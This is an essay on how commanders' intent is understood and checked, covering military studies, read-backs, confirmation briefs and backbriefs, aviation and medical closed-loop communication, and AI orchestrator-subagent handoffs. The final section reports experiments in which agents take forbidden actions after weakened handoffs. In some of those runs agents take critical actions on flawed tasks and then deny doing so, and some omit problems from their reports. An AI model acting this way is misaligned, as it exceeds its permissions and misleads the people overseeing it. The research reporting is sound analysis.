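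*Communication Of Intent In Military Command and Control Systems* (Shattuck and Woods, 2000) describes a study in which each battalion commander said what he expected his company commanders to do. The company commanders then thought aloud on video as they decided how to respond. The battalion commanders watched the tapes and judged whether the responses matched what they had expected.

The battalion commanders accepted 17 of the 32 responses, or 53 percent. The researchers rejected six of those 17. In three, the company commander stayed where he was, as his superior wanted, but only because he had misinterpreted the information. In the other three, the battalion commander accepted a substantially different decision because the subordinate was "thinking along the right lines". That left 11 matches, or 34 percent of all responses.

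The researchers designed only situations that the written plan no longer covered, so the result doesn't mean that soldiers misunderstand two thirds of their orders. When a battle goes as planned, a company commander can follow his orders without thinking about the intent.

### What the company commanders did

The successful company commanders first worked out where the friendly and enemy forces were. They referred to the intent statement and to procedures in the battalion order, and recognised that they had to coordinate with their neighbours before acting.

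The unsuccessful subordinates generally didn't mention the intent statement. One started a move he didn't have time to finish. A few refused to act until they had more information, and some ignored the report's information about the enemy. Others stuck to their assigned mission when a major event nearby threatened the battalion's larger aim, much as Grouchy kept marching to Wavre after he heard the guns at Waterloo.

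Neither account gives the number of commanders who behaved in each of these ways, so it is hard to tell whether consulting the intent statement led to better decisions or abler officers were simply the ones who both consulted it and decided well. Some of the failures may also have had causes other than misunderstanding. An officer who starts a move he can't finish in time may know exactly what his superior wants but be bad at judging distances.

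Some battalion and company commanders also disagreed about the meaning of standard military terms. Shattuck gives the example of "delay", which could lead a subordinate to the wrong decision. In American doctrine, a force that delays an enemy gives up ground to gain time. A company commander who took the word in its everyday sense might stand and fight. This kind of ambiguity is hard to catch because each officer thinks the word is clear and sees no reason to ask.

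The company commanders had served under their battalion commanders for between one week and 21 months, and those who had served longer did no better. But with only 16 officers, a correlation would have to reach about 0.5 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

### How much weight the 34 percent can bear

The result depends on which responses count as matches.

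| What counts as a match | Matches out of 32 | Share | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everything the battalion commanders accepted | 17 | 53% | 36–69% |
| The same, without the three lucky matches | 14 | 44% | 28–61% |
| The same, also without the three "right lines" responses | 11 | 34% | 20–52% |

These are Wilson intervals, a standard way to estimate the uncertainty in a percentage from a small sample. They treat the 32 responses as independent, but each company commander gave two of them, and each battalion commander's wording and standards affected eight. If responses within a battalion had a correlation of 0.2, for example, the 32 would carry only as much information as about 13 independent ones, and the interval around 34 percent would run from about 15 to 61 percent.

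The standard itself is also a problem. Stewart points out that the battalion commanders seem to have judged whether a response matched their own solution, not whether it fell within their intent. Suppose Strong Vincent had expected Joshua Chamberlain to hold his hill at Gettysburg by firing from behind the rocks. By this standard, Chamberlain's charge would have been a mismatch, even though he held the hill.

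If an intent statement is meant to leave room for judgment, the three "right lines" responses should count as successes, which makes 44 percent a better estimate than 34. Some of the 15 responses that the battalion commanders rejected might also have served the commanders' purpose. The researchers published only corrections that lower the score, and they report no similar review of the rejected responses.

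Shattuck and Woods argue that an intent statement should mark out a range of acceptable solutions. The Army taught commanders to include a purpose, a method and an end state, and in this study the method was often so specific that it amounted to a route. If something unexpected blocked the route, the statement didn't help subordinates find another. Australian doctrine from 2024, quoted in *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), still defines intent as purpose, method and end state. A short description of the method can help neighbouring units coordinate, but a detailed one only repeats the plan.

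### Explicit and implicit intent

The Canadian defence scientists Ross Pigeau and Carol McCann divide intent into an explicit part, which the commander states, and an implicit part, which the commander leaves unsaid for convenience but assumes others understand. They compare the two to an iceberg, with the explicit part above the water. Common intent, in their terms, is the explicit and implicit intent that a commander and subordinates share.

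*Measuring Common Intent during Effects Based Planning* (Farrell, 2004) gives the example of an order to capture a hill. The commander may also expect, without saying so, that the troops will do minimal damage or use only aircraft. A subordinate fills such gaps from training, experience and national habits. Orders have to leave some intent implicit because none could state everything, but this causes misreadings when the recipient doesn't share the commander's unstated assumptions.

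Sometimes a subordinate can serve the implicit part of a commander's intent only by departing from the explicit part. Stewart retells a story about a Prussian officer who excused a tactical mistake by saying he had followed his superior's direction. Prince Frederick Charles replied that the king had made the officer a major because he would "know when not to obey".

Officers also differ in which part of an order they rely on. In a survey that Stewart cites, A. D. Firth asked 30 British and 30 American army officers whether the task, its purpose or the higher commander's intent mattered most to them as commanders. More than 80 percent of the British chose the intent, and none chose the task. Of the Americans, 40 percent chose the intent, and the rest split about evenly between task and purpose. If a British general puts the essential point in the intent paragraph, some American subordinates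 might therefore give more weight to the task. But the survey recorded only what officers said, and they may act differently under pressure.

Stewart suggests that American commanders tend to treat intent as a guide to one solution, while British and Canadian commanders treat it as a boundary. The evidence for this is weak. In a multinational exercise, Farrell found that the British expected the commander to be closely involved in planning, the Germans expected only high-level guidance, and the Americans were in between.

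### Testing a headquarters with true and false statements

That exercise, Multinational Experiment 3 in 2004, included a more direct test of understanding. Andrew Leggatt gave more than 100 staff members statements about what the commander wanted, as Stewart describes in a chapter of *Command Intent* (Stouffer and Farley, 2008). The commander, a U.S. Marine Corps general, helped word the statements and chose six for each of four days. The staff marked each one true or false and rated their confidence. This test suits the idea of intent as a boundary, because the staff had to judge what lay outside the intent as well as inside it.

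Participants in countries where English was not the main language did significantly worse than the others, but were just as confident. They may have misunderstood the commander, or only the test statements. If they misunderstood the commander, they apparently didn't know it, so he could not have relied on them to ask questions.

The teams closest to the commander in the organisation did best. All the teams were about equally good at recognising true statements, but the more distant teams accepted more false ones. They knew what the commander wanted but were less sure what he didn't want. Orders rarely include that information. According to Stewart's chapter, only five of the 35 American intent statements that Gary Klein analysed named an outcome to avoid.

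Farrell analyzed the same exercise and found that the staff classified about 70 percent of the statements correctly. Guessing every time would give about 50 percent. If the staff guessed whenever they didn't know, they knew the answer to about 40 percent. Farrell's and Leggatt's papers differ on how many people took part and whether the statements tested implicit intent, perhaps because they used different data sets.

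Farrell also asked staff groups how far one another's actions fitted the commander's intent, and rated common intent between medium and low. The headquarters, about 64 people spread over several countries, never produced the final order it was supposed to write. That fits his theory that a staff needs common intent to plan well, but the staff also lacked training and rehearsal and reorganised themselves in the first two days, which could also explain the failure. He lists at least 18 differences that complicate comparison with a NATO headquarters that did the same exercise in one building.

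### Better tools and a worse score

*Interpreting Commander's Intent* (Thomas, Pierce and colleagues, 2007) tested whether people understand a commander better when they can talk to him more easily, using an exercise with Singaporean and American staff in October 2006. In the first run, participants had email, text chat, a shared drive and, if they were in the same place, face-to-face meetings. A second group also had voice calls, video conferences, and documents and maps that several people could edit together.

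Stewart's chapter reports that the first group, which had the basic tools, scored significantly better on true-or-false statements than the second, which had better ones. The result is a reason not to assume that more communication produces more understanding, but it is not good evidence that the better tools did harm. In the first group, 67 percent had served in peacekeeping or similar operations, compared with 18 percent of those who answered the question in the second. The exercise was about peace enforcement, so the first group's experience could explain its advantage. Only 21 people in the first run and 23 in the second completed all the tests, fewer than half of those in the roles the researchers were studying. Thomas and colleagues also treated understanding the situation and understanding the commander's intent as interchangeable, although a person can know where the enemy is without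 knowing what the commander wants done about it.

### A training card for company commanders

*Scenario-based Training for Development of Leader-Subordinate Mental Models and Cohesion* (Orvis, Ruark and Ratwani, 2014) describes a test of a folding card that helps a company commander discuss imaginary situations with subordinates. The commander describes a scenario and asks "what if" questions. The subordinates say what they would do and why, and the commander explains where their answers differ from what he or she would want. The scenarios need not be about combat. In one sample, a soldier has seen a comrade's wife flirting with other men and asks what to do.

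The researchers tried the card with 166 soldiers in 49 teams. The soldiers spent about 25 minutes learning to use it and then discussed two scenarios, one tactical and one social, for 45 to 75 minutes. Before and after, they filled in questionnaires that measured how closely subordinates' answers matched their leader's. The match improved significantly, and 70 percent of participants said they had learned something about the leader's intent. On average, they rated the card's usefulness 3.73 out of 5.

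There was no comparison group, so the card may have worked no better than an hour of ordinary conversation. Some teams were officers on a course, with a leader chosen at random, and almost any discussion might have taught them something about one another. The match could also improve because the leader moved towards the subordinates' view, which might be a good result but would not show that the subordinates had learned what the leader wants. The researchers also did not test whether the teams made better decisions in a new situation.

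### Agreement and good judgment

The evidence on how well subordinates understand intent is thin. Most of these studies asked staff to classify statements or soldiers to fill in questionnaires, and none took place in combat. Shattuck's study came closer to a real decision but included only 16 company commanders. Stewart's chapter describes a similar test by Peter Murphy in the Australian Army, which had too few participants for formal analysis. In one of Murphy's scenarios, three subordinate commanders largely agreed with one another but not with their superior, so officers who check their understanding with one another and agree may still all have misunderstood.

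All these studies also measure agreement with a superior, not whether the superior was right. Longstreet understood what Lee wanted at Pickett's Charge, so he would have scored well, but the attack was a disaster. A subordinate who sees that the plan has failed and finds a better way to achieve its purpose might score badly.

British researchers have proposed asking the superior a broader question: "Do these orders use the available forces to best serve my intent?" This would allow more than one good answer, but the superior would still judge by his own idea of success. In Shattuck and Woods's study, former battalion commanders watched the tapes as neutral observers and commented on how each battalion communicated intent. They could also have scored each response by whether it was likely to achieve the battalion commander's stated purpose, without knowing what response he had expected.

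## Checking understanding with read-backs, confirmation briefs and backbriefs

Armies have three routine ways to check whether a subordinate has understood an order before anyone acts on it. In a read-back, the recipient repeats the message. In a confirmation brief, the recipient explains it. In a backbrief, the recipient describes the plan for carrying out the order.

### The three procedures

Read-backs are used mostly over radio and telephone. SKYbrary's *Read-back or Hear-back* (2024), an entry in an aviation safety reference, gives the international definition, in which the receiving station repeats the message, or the relevant part of it, so that the sender can confirm it arrived correctly. The recipient does this as soon as the message ends, and answering only "roger" doesn't count as a read-back. The sender then compares each number, name and time with what he sent, and confirms or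 corrects it.

The U.S. Army dictionary *Operational Terms* says that subordinate leaders give the confirmation brief to the higher commander immediately after the operation order. *Rehearsal Types, Techniques, and Considerations*, an Army newsletter based on a 1997 manual, says the brief should cover the commander's intent, the subordinates' own task and purpose, and how their unit's mission relates to the missions of other units. The commander listens for subordinates who have misunderstood their purpose or forgotten a neighbouring unit. The newsletter suggests that a sergeant draw sketch maps on butcher paper while the commander gives the order, so that subordinates can brief from them straight away.

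The backbrief comes later, when the subordinate has at least the beginnings of a plan. The commander looks for problems in both that plan and his own. If a company commander can't make the timings work, the battalion's order may be at fault. Older Army guidance recommends holding the backbrief at a spot overlooking the ground, and holding extra ones when people are tired or a new commander has just arrived.

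The U.S. Marine Corps uses the name "confirmation brief" for a somewhat different check. In Marine Corps University's *8-22 Confirmation Brief*, subordinate commanders give the brief after the planners have handed over the finished plan and everyone has drilled it. According to the university's *8-23 Brief Purpose*, the commander uses it to hear how they understand his intent and how they "intend to accomplish the mission". The Army would call the second part a backbrief. An Army company commander attached to a Marine regiment could therefore arrive for a confirmation brief without a plan for carrying out the mission.

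### A read-back that passes

Suppose the general in the invented case of the Alder bridge radios his order directly to the brigade commander, saying, "Secure the Alder bridge and deny it to the enemy, if possible before noon." The brigade commander repeats this word for word, and the general answers, "Correct." The read-back is accurate, but the brigade commander still intends to blow up the bridge.

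The general then asks him to explain his task and purpose. "To stop the enemy crossing the river," he says. This is true but incomplete. The general could stop there, but he also asks which other units the task affects. "None, sir. Nobody can use the bridge once it's down." The general tells him that the supply wagons are due to cross at noon and that he wants the bridge standing. The exchange takes less than a minute.

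Half an hour later the brigade commander gives his backbrief. He plans to block the road to the bridge with felled trees, and the general points out that the wagons need that road. The confirmation brief could not have revealed this problem, because the brigade commander had not yet decided where to put his obstacles.

### Read-backs in air traffic control

Much of the best evidence on read-backs comes from aviation, where recordings let researchers compare each instruction with the pilot's reply. In the early 1990s, researchers examined 49 hours of tape from ten American control towers for the Federal Aviation Administration. Fewer than 1 percent of the 8,444 messages from controllers to pilots led to a communication error. Related studies from the same decade found about one read-back error an hour on each radio frequency. Controllers failed to correct about 40 percent of these errors,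 so one would go uncorrected on each frequency roughly every two and a half hours.

A later study of approach control, which handles aircraft near airports, found much higher rates. Pilots made errors in 6 percent of read-backs, and controllers missed 92 percent of those errors. At those rates, about one read-back in 18 would contain an uncorrected error. Differences in method may explain much of the gap. Controllers may also knowingly let trivial slips pass, so counting errors more strictly would tend to raise both figures.

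On either set of figures, pilots repeat instructions fairly reliably, but controllers are much less reliable at catching the mistakes. According to SKYbrary, a controller may discover an uncorrected error only when the screen shows the aircraft departing from its clearance. Researchers who studied incident reports described another failure, in which the controller gives a wrong instruction, the pilot repeats it correctly, and the controller doesn't notice the mistake.

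These rates probably overstate how well read-backs would work for military orders. Controllers and pilots use standard phrases, and much of what they exchange is numbers. In a study of air traffic around Kansas City, most read-back errors involved radio frequency changes. A read-back is well suited to catching a wrong digit in a map reference, but that kind of error was not the problem with Burnside's order to Franklin.

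### Closed loops in medicine

Medical teams use a similar check, called closed-loop communication, which they adapted from the military and aviation. *Effect of blindfolding the lead resuscitator on frequency of closed-loop communication* divides it into three parts: the sender asks a named person to do something, that person acknowledges the request aloud, and the sender confirms that they heard the reply.

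Teams often leave out part of the loop. *Completeness and Audibility of Verbal Orders for Medications and Blood Products* reports that observers of trauma resuscitations found closed loops for 111 of 151 medication orders (74 percent) and 13 of 21 blood orders (62 percent). The study was prompted by a mistake in which a young woman with O-negative blood received O-positive blood after an incomplete spoken order. A read-back alone might not have prevented this, because a nurse who accurately repeats an incomplete order omits the same information.

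*The use of specific coordination behaviours to manage information processing* compared trauma teams in simulations and with real patients. Most confirmations were a bare "yes" or "OK", which the paper did not count as a closed loop. Closed loops made up a small share of what the teams said, and a significantly smaller share with real patients than in simulations, so a team's performance in training may be a poor guide to what it does at work. In *Teamwork Training With a Multiplayer Game in Health Care*, the recipients of requests usually confirmed them, but the senders usually didn't respond to the confirmation.

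Whether closed loops improve results is less certain. *Flexible knowledge repertoires* cites studies of obstetric emergencies in which teams that used them managed critical tasks more efficiently, and *Non-technical skills and teamwork in trauma* links them to faster resuscitation. These are associations, and a well-drilled team may both repeat its orders and work quickly without one causing the other.

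### What army trainers saw

The Army's evidence on its own briefs is thinner. *Needs Emphasis*, a digest of trends from its exercises, records 17 observations of poor battalion-level rehearsals in five half-year periods between late 1993 and early 1996. One complaint was that company rehearsals were too often "no more than backbriefs", meaning that leaders described the plan when they should have been practising it. The digest counts problems but doesn't give failure rates or show how many misunderstandings the backbriefs caught.

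They do suggest that units confuse a check on understanding with practice. Units could also make the opposite mistake and rely on practice to check understanding. According to the U.S. Army's *Synchronizing Operations in Time, Space, Purpose*, leaders at a full rehearsal generally don't go over anything that the order, the confirmation brief or the backbrief has already covered. If a company commander nodded through those without understanding them, the rehearsal may not reveal it.

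### The checks set against the historical errors

The times below are estimates, and they assume that somebody thought of asking.

| Error | Check most likely to catch it | Time needed | Was there time? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Balaklava: which guns | Confirmation brief to Nolan | Seconds, or at least half an hour if Nolan had to ask Raglan | Yes to ask Nolan; doubtful to ask Raglan |
| Fredericksburg: size of the attack | Confirmation brief by telegraph | Under an hour | Yes |
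| Gettysburg: how big a fight Lee would accept | Confirmation brief, carried by the aide Ewell sent anyway | Almost none extra | Yes |
| Suvla Bay: importance of the hills | Confirmation brief before the landing | A few hours | Yes, about a week |
| My Lai: treatment of villagers | Confirmation brief, if Barker asked about them | Minutes | Yes, the day before |
| Waterloo: Grouchy's route | Backbrief naming the bridges | About nine hours by courier | Yes, overnight |
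| Marne: Hentsch's powers | Confirmation brief to Moltke, in writing | Minutes | Yes |
| Dogger Bank: two signals read as one | Confirmation brief; a read-back would have passed | Several minutes, with Lion's lamps and wireless out | Probably not |
| Jutland: the battleships' missed first turn | Read-back | A minute or two | Yes |
| Leyte Gulf: the unguarded strait | None of the three; a direct question to Halsey | Over two and a half hours | Yes, the evening before |
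| Pearl Harbor: the wrong alert | Confirmation brief, compared with the order | Minutes to compare | Yes, ten days |

Lack of time seldom prevented a correction. At Suvla Bay, before Waterloo and before Pearl Harbor, the subordinate told his superior roughly how he understood his task, and the superior did not correct him. At Jutland, Lion's staff hauled down the signal although the battleships had not repeated it. These failures resemble the controllers' missed corrections, and more reporting by subordinates would not have prevented them.

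Leyte Gulf is in the table because all three checks run up a chain of command, and neither admiral there commanded the other, so Kinkaid had no order from Halsey to brief back. The part of the confirmation brief about other units comes closest to a remedy, but it would have helped only if it had led Kinkaid to ask Halsey about Halsey's actions.

The table also makes checking look easier than it is, because we know which orders went wrong and which question would have exposed the error. A commander at the time would also have had to check many orders that his subordinates had understood correctly.

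### What the checks miss

A backbrief tests the subordinate's plan but doesn't show what he will do if it fails. The company commanders in Shattuck's study had briefed their plans back, but many of their later decisions still weren't what their superiors wanted. In the Alder bridge case, the general could ask, "What will you do if the enemy gets there before the wagons?" The brigade commander might hold the bridge at any cost or blow it up after all, and the general can't tell which from what he has said so far. A commander has time for two or three such questions, so he should ask about the most likely surprises and anything his subordinate couldn't undo.

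A confirmation brief can also become just a long read-back, because a nervous subordinate who has just heard the intent paragraph will be tempted to recite it. The commander learns more by asking the subordinate to restate the intent in other words, or to describe a result the commander would not want.

Subordinates are often reluctant to question a superior. General Short before Pearl Harbor and Admiral Mitscher at Leyte Gulf both kept their opinions to themselves. In *Interprofessional Paediatric High-Fidelity Simulation Training*, a nursing student did speak up during a mock emergency, telling the team that it was too soon for another dose of adrenaline. But the team leader was a medical student, who has less authority over a team than a general has over subordinates.

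A confirmation brief overcomes some of this reluctance, because the commander has asked for it and the subordinate doesn't have to admit to any doubt. It helps less when a subordinate understands the order but thinks it is wrong. He can recite his task correctly, satisfy the commander and go off to carry it out.

U.S. Army doctrine asks subordinates, where possible, to report what they intend to do and then do it unless the commander forbids it. This saves time, but it means that silence counts as permission, which is how Short interpreted Washington's silence. Before doing anything irreversible, the subordinate should wait for explicit approval if there is time to get it.

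### When a check costs too much

A check is worth making if it is likely to prevent more harm than the delay causes. Suppose there is a one in 20 chance that a subordinate has misread an order, and that a half-hour check would catch the mistake four times out of five. The check then catches a misreading in four cases out of 100 but causes a delay in all 100. If the delay causes ten casualties on average, the check is worthwhile only if a misreading would cause more than 250. No commander knows these numbers, but the arithmetic shows why a ten-second read-back is nearly always worthwhile and a half-hour ride to check an order often isn't.

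When a subordinate can't decide whether to consult the commander or seize a fleeting opportunity, the Army's guidance is to seize it, so long as the action fits the commander's intent. That is sensible advice for pursuing a beaten enemy, but bad advice for someone who isn't sure what the intent was.

Briefs have other drawbacks besides delay. *Rehearsal Types, Techniques, and Considerations* warns that a gathering of commanders and their vehicles can attract the enemy's attention, and that the enemy may be listening to the radio. Higher headquarters can also use up time that smaller units need for their own preparations. If a battalion commander hears four company commanders for 15 minutes each, with all of them present, every company loses its commander for an hour. That hour may be well spent, since each can notice when a neighbour's plan conflicts with his own. If it isn't, the battalion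 commander could follow the newsletter's suggestion for rehearsals and attend to the company with the main task himself while his operations officer goes to the others.

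## Passing tasks through AI agents: which causes of distortion recur

Armies developed these checks for people, but AI agents now pass tasks down a chain too. An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, to carry out a task through steps such as searching the web or writing code. One agent, called the orchestrator, may split a large job into parts and send each part to a subagent in a written message, the handoff.

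*Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants to know when five books came out. The orchestrator sends each title to a different subagent. Each subagent starts with some general instructions and the orchestrator's message, and never sees what the user wrote. It searches the web and returns an answer, and the orchestrator sees the answer but not the searches. Developers divide work like this partly because models tend to do worse as their input gets longer. But it puts the subagent in the same position as the brigade commander at the Alder bridge, who had only the staff captain's copy.

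Most of the historical causes turn up again in experiments with such agents.

| Cause | Historical example | Among AI agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Miscopying | Raglan's misquotation of his third order | Rare with strong models, common with very small ones |
| A requirement weakens | The hills at Suvla Bay | Common in tests |
| The sender's doubts disappear | Barker's doubt that the villagers would be at market | Common in the one model tested |
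| The sender leaves something out | What Raglan could see from the ridge | Happens, but apparently not with the strongest models |
| The relay adds something | Nolan's word "attack" | Happens, mostly on subjects the model doesn't know |
| Nobody questions an unclear order | Burnside's order to Franklin | Common |
| Events overtake the order | Lee's order to Longstreet | Not tested directly |
| The report back omits a problem | Short's reply before Pearl Harbor | Happens |
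| Pride and feuds | Lucan, Nolan and Cardigan | No counterpart in these experiments |

### Copying

Zeng (2026) tested copying in isolation in *Faithful, Not Corrective*. Each brief contained twelve invented facts, such as who owned a job, when it was due and what was forbidden. Over six relays, each agent rewrote the whole brief for the next, which saw only that message. A strong model, DeepSeek-v4-flash, then answered twelve questions from the latest message, and a program compared the answers with the original facts.

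When the same strong model also relayed the messages, at least 97.3 percent of the facts survived all six relays in each of five formats. With a very small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, between 61 and 82 percent survived. Giving the strong model some analysis to do at each relay made its messages longer but changed its accuracy by less than two percentage points. The best format was ordinary English with an instruction to keep every fact and copy names and numbers exactly.

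Accurate copying also preserves mistakes. In some of the small model's chains, Zeng replaced a person's name with a wrong one after the third relay. Three relays later, the wrong name remained in 83 to 100 percent of chains, depending on the format. Correct names survived about as often. The agents had little chance of correcting the name, because they never saw the original and nothing else in the brief revealed it. The error did no detectable damage to the other eleven facts. Zeng did not plant errors in the strong model's chains, but a model that copies almost perfectly would presumably pass on a plausible wrong name too.

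Zeng told every agent to pass on the complete brief, which makes this an easy test. An orchestrator normally has to select from the brief and rewrite it, much as a corps commander does with orders. Zeng cites work by Ao and colleagues in which accuracy fell from 90.7 to 22.5 percent over five stages of delegation, and suggests that the difference depends on whether the stages transform the content or only repeat it.

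### Why losses don't build up at a steady rate

It is natural to suppose that a message loses a little at every relay. Suppose each relay has the same chance, ε, of spoiling a given fact, and nobody repairs the damage. The fact survives one relay with probability 1 − ε and k relays with probability (1 − ε)^k, so the chance that it arrives spoiled is

1 − (1 − ε)^k

Small error rates add up as an order is passed along. If each person has a 5 percent chance of distorting a given fact, the chance that at least one of six people distorts it is 1 − 0.95^6, or about 26 percent.

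The measurements mostly don't fit this formula. When Zeng's strong model wrote its messages as a list of labels and values, it lost 2.7 percent of the facts at the first relay and practically none afterwards. At a steady 2.7 percent per relay, it would have lost about 15 percent by the sixth. When the small model wrote in JSON, a format with fixed labelled fields, it lost 20 percent at the first relay and about 25 percent after six, whereas the formula predicts 74 percent. The formula came closest when the small model wrote ordinary English with the instruction to be exact. It lost 3.8 percent at the first relay and 18 percent after six, compared with a predicted 21 percent.

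The mismatch is larger in longer chains. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, passed a short news article through 100 relays, telling each agent to share "the important parts". They tracked 26 details, such as names, dates and sums of money. On average, about nine remained after 20 relays, and about nine after 100. If the early rate of loss had continued, almost none would have survived.

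One reason is that some details are lost much more easily than others. The name of the city survived in every chain, while percentages and quotations mostly disappeared within a few relays. After that, the remaining details are those the model tends to keep. The first relay also differs from the rest because it turns somebody else's text into the model's own kind of summary, while later relays rewrite text that already has that form.

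This makes the first handoff the most worth checking. The same may not be true of armies, where each echelon turns the order into new tasks for its own units, so every relay is rather like a first handoff.

### Requirements that stop requiring anything

*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied a less obvious kind of loss, in which the handoff still mentions a condition but no longer presents it as binding. In one example, a reviewing agent finds that a document must not leave the company because the security team hasn't approved it. In the handoff, the missing approval becomes "a formality" that should not hold up the deadline. The next agent acknowledges that approval is missing but still asks to send the document.

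The main experiment had 1,296 runs on invented office tasks, using six model configurations. In every run, the reviewer had correctly identified the condition. The researchers then varied how another agent wrote the handoff and recorded what the receiving agent tried to do.

| How the agent wrote the handoff | Condition weakened or lost | Forbidden action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Passed the condition on directly | 0% | 0% |
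| Put the deadline first | 34% | 28% |
| Cited an earlier case or exception | 38% | 24% |
| Left the approval for the next agent to sort out | 77% | 61% |
| Repeated that the risk was low | 76% | 33% |
| Summarised through several simulated stages | 97% | 32% |

The researchers also ran each of 64 damaged handoffs through two versions of the receiving agent. The agent chose a forbidden action in 85.2 percent of these runs. It never did so when the researchers restored the full condition, which stated that work must stop, what was missing, who could approve it and what to do in the meantime.

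Another comparison suggests that, of these, the instruction to stop matters most. Adding only that instruction reduced the rate of forbidden actions from 81 percent to zero, while naming only the missing approval reduced it to 73 percent. At Suvla Bay, Hamilton's headquarters kept explaining why the hills mattered after it had stopped requiring Stopford to take them early, but the explanation did not make up for the dropped requirement.

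The forbidden-action figures probably overstate the danger in ordinary use. Sun and colleagues told the receiving agents to treat the handoff as authoritative and not to let its caveats stop them, so an agent that ignored a caveat was partly following instructions. They also designed the handoffs to produce particular distortions. The damage to the handoffs is harder to dismiss. Even a light summary weakened the condition in a quarter of runs, although none of those runs led to a forbidden action.

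### What happens to expressed uncertainty

Barker doubted that all the villagers would be away from My Lai, but his doubt never reached Medina. Agents also tend to drop doubts. In the article that Ghafouri and Ferrara had agents relay, a councilman warned that the budget was "likely to increase". Hedged phrases like this had a half-life of one relay, the shortest of any kind of detail. Ghafouri and Ferrara tracked only two such phrases, so the exact figure means little.

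Their second experiment is better evidence. They wrote ten versions of a text about artificial sweeteners, ranging from very tentative to absolutely certain, and sent each through 100 chains of 100 relays. The versions initially scored from 2.4 to 7.2 on a ten-point scale of assertiveness. By the end, the tentative versions had become more confident and the most confident ones less so, and all scored around 4.4, within 0.6 points of one another.

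So the agents made guesses and established facts sound similarly certain, which may be worse for a recipient who has to decide what to rely on than if everything had sounded more certain. The same pull towards the middle could weaken a condition into a caveat and strengthen a guess into a statement. But this is speculative, because Sun and colleagues used different models and materials, and the sweetener texts were not orders.

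Ghafouri and Ferrara used a single model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, and few working systems relay a message 100 times. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), an audit of 576 simulated social experiments with language models, gives another reason for caution. When the researchers repeated five experiments under stricter conditions, some of the reported effects vanished or reversed, including the decay of messages in a "telephone game", where players pass a whispered message along a line. The audit was mainly aimed at claims about human society, which Ghafouri and Ferrara's measurements of agents don't depend on. But it also objected to agents that have no memory and merely rephrase what they receive, like those in the sweetener chains.

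### What the sender leaves out or adds

*AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can build software for a business. An orchestrator interviews a simulated customer, explores the customer's systems and then writes instructions for a coding subagent, which sees nothing else. In about 10 percent of builds, the orchestrator left out the exact names of the program's input or output fields, even though it had access to them, and the subagent could only guess.

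A small mismatch in a name can stop a program from working. One program built by Claude Haiku 4.5 failed before the real test began because it was written to read a field called "message", but the test supplied one called "messages". The handoff may not have caused that mismatch. Srivastava and colleagues found no handoff loss in the strongest models, so the loss may fade as models improve.

Orchestrators also add details they weren't given, as Lucan seems to have done when he passed his order to Cardigan and named a target that Raglan never chose. When a user asked GPT-5 for the release year of *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez, it told the subagent to find the year of the Lord Huron song of that name. The subagent replied 2015, which was correct for the song but not for the novel.

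Additions like this were common in *Lost in Delegation*, which tested four models released in 2025. When GPT-5 delegated questions about older books, it usually specified that the title was a book or novel, and was right most of the time. For books published after its training data ended, only 4 to 6 percent of such additions were correct. An orchestrator draws the details it adds from its training, so it is most likely to mislead a subagent about things its training didn't cover.

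This probably explains part of the difference in overall accuracy. On older facts, a single agent that did its own searches and an orchestrator that had to delegate everything were each right 77 percent of the time. On newer facts, the single agent was right 75 percent of the time and the orchestrator 66 percent. The orchestrator and its subagents were copies of the same model, so even identical training did not prevent misunderstandings. Similarly, long service together did not noticeably help the company commanders in Shattuck's study.

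### Unclear orders and unasked questions

Franklin called Burnside's order "incongruous and contradictory", but he didn't telegraph to ask what it meant. Language models also tend not to ask about ambiguities they can recognise. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten models 1,000 trivia questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. "Who played Annie?", for instance, has a different answer for each film version. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised 60 to 80 percent of the ambiguous ones. When simply given the questions, even the model that asked for clarification most often did so only about 5 percent of the time. The models asked even less often when they were also given relevant passages.

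Su and Cardie suggest that training is responsible, because people reward answers that seem helpful, but they did not test this. They also used older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and their tests involved guesses about films, where a mistake does no harm.

In *AGENTABSTAIN*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models, most of them newer, on tasks where a wrong guess could matter. They wrote 263 pairs of tasks, each with one sound task and one that had a single flaw, such as a missing detail, an ambiguous instruction or two contradictory requirements. The agent was supposed to carry out the sound task and refuse or ask about the flawed one. On average, the models handled 80.6 percent of the sound tasks correctly but only 59.1 percent of the flawed ones. Only Claude Opus 4.7 did better on the flawed tasks than on the sound ones.

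In 17.8 percent of the runs on flawed tasks, the agent failed without doing damage, because it took no critical action but did not report a problem. It took the critical action in 19.7 percent, and in another 2.6 percent it did so and then claimed it had not. In one task, several models cancelled a customer's flight before noticing that the instructions for rebooking it were contradictory. The models held back about as often when a task would change something as when it only asked for information, so possible harm did not make them noticeably more careful.

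Some of the flaws became apparent only during the work, for example when two records disagreed. In 74 percent of the failures on these tasks, the agent had already received evidence of the flaw but carried on, as Grouchy did when he heard the guns at Waterloo. These tasks are the closest in these experiments to an order that events have made out of date, but in Liu and colleagues' tasks the flaw was there from the start. A direct test would change the situation after the orchestrator had sent its message.

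Models also learn too little from people when they do ask. The simulated customers in AppSci-Bench revealed details only in answer to questions, and Claude Opus 5 drew out 65 percent of the withheld requirements. Human specialists averaged about 83 percent in 13 recorded attempts. They typically asked more than 20 questions and kept asking new ones as they worked, while the agents tended to ask first and then build. The comparison is small, and two of the human attempts drew out less than half of the requirements.

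### Reports that leave out the problem

Short's report before Pearl Harbor did not mention reconnaissance, and nobody in Washington asked why. Subagents also leave things out of their reports. In one of Stojanovska and colleagues' examples, an orchestrator told a subagent to get economic growth figures from the World Bank's website. The subagent didn't report that the site had blocked it, so the orchestrator kept sending requests that were blocked in the same way.

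When a website refused access, single agents still got about 73 percent of the affected items right, compared with 52 to 54 percent for systems that delegated. The gap is large, though the affected items may not have been equally difficult. Single agents probably did better because they see the error message and can try another source, whereas an orchestrator learns of the error only if the subagent reports it.

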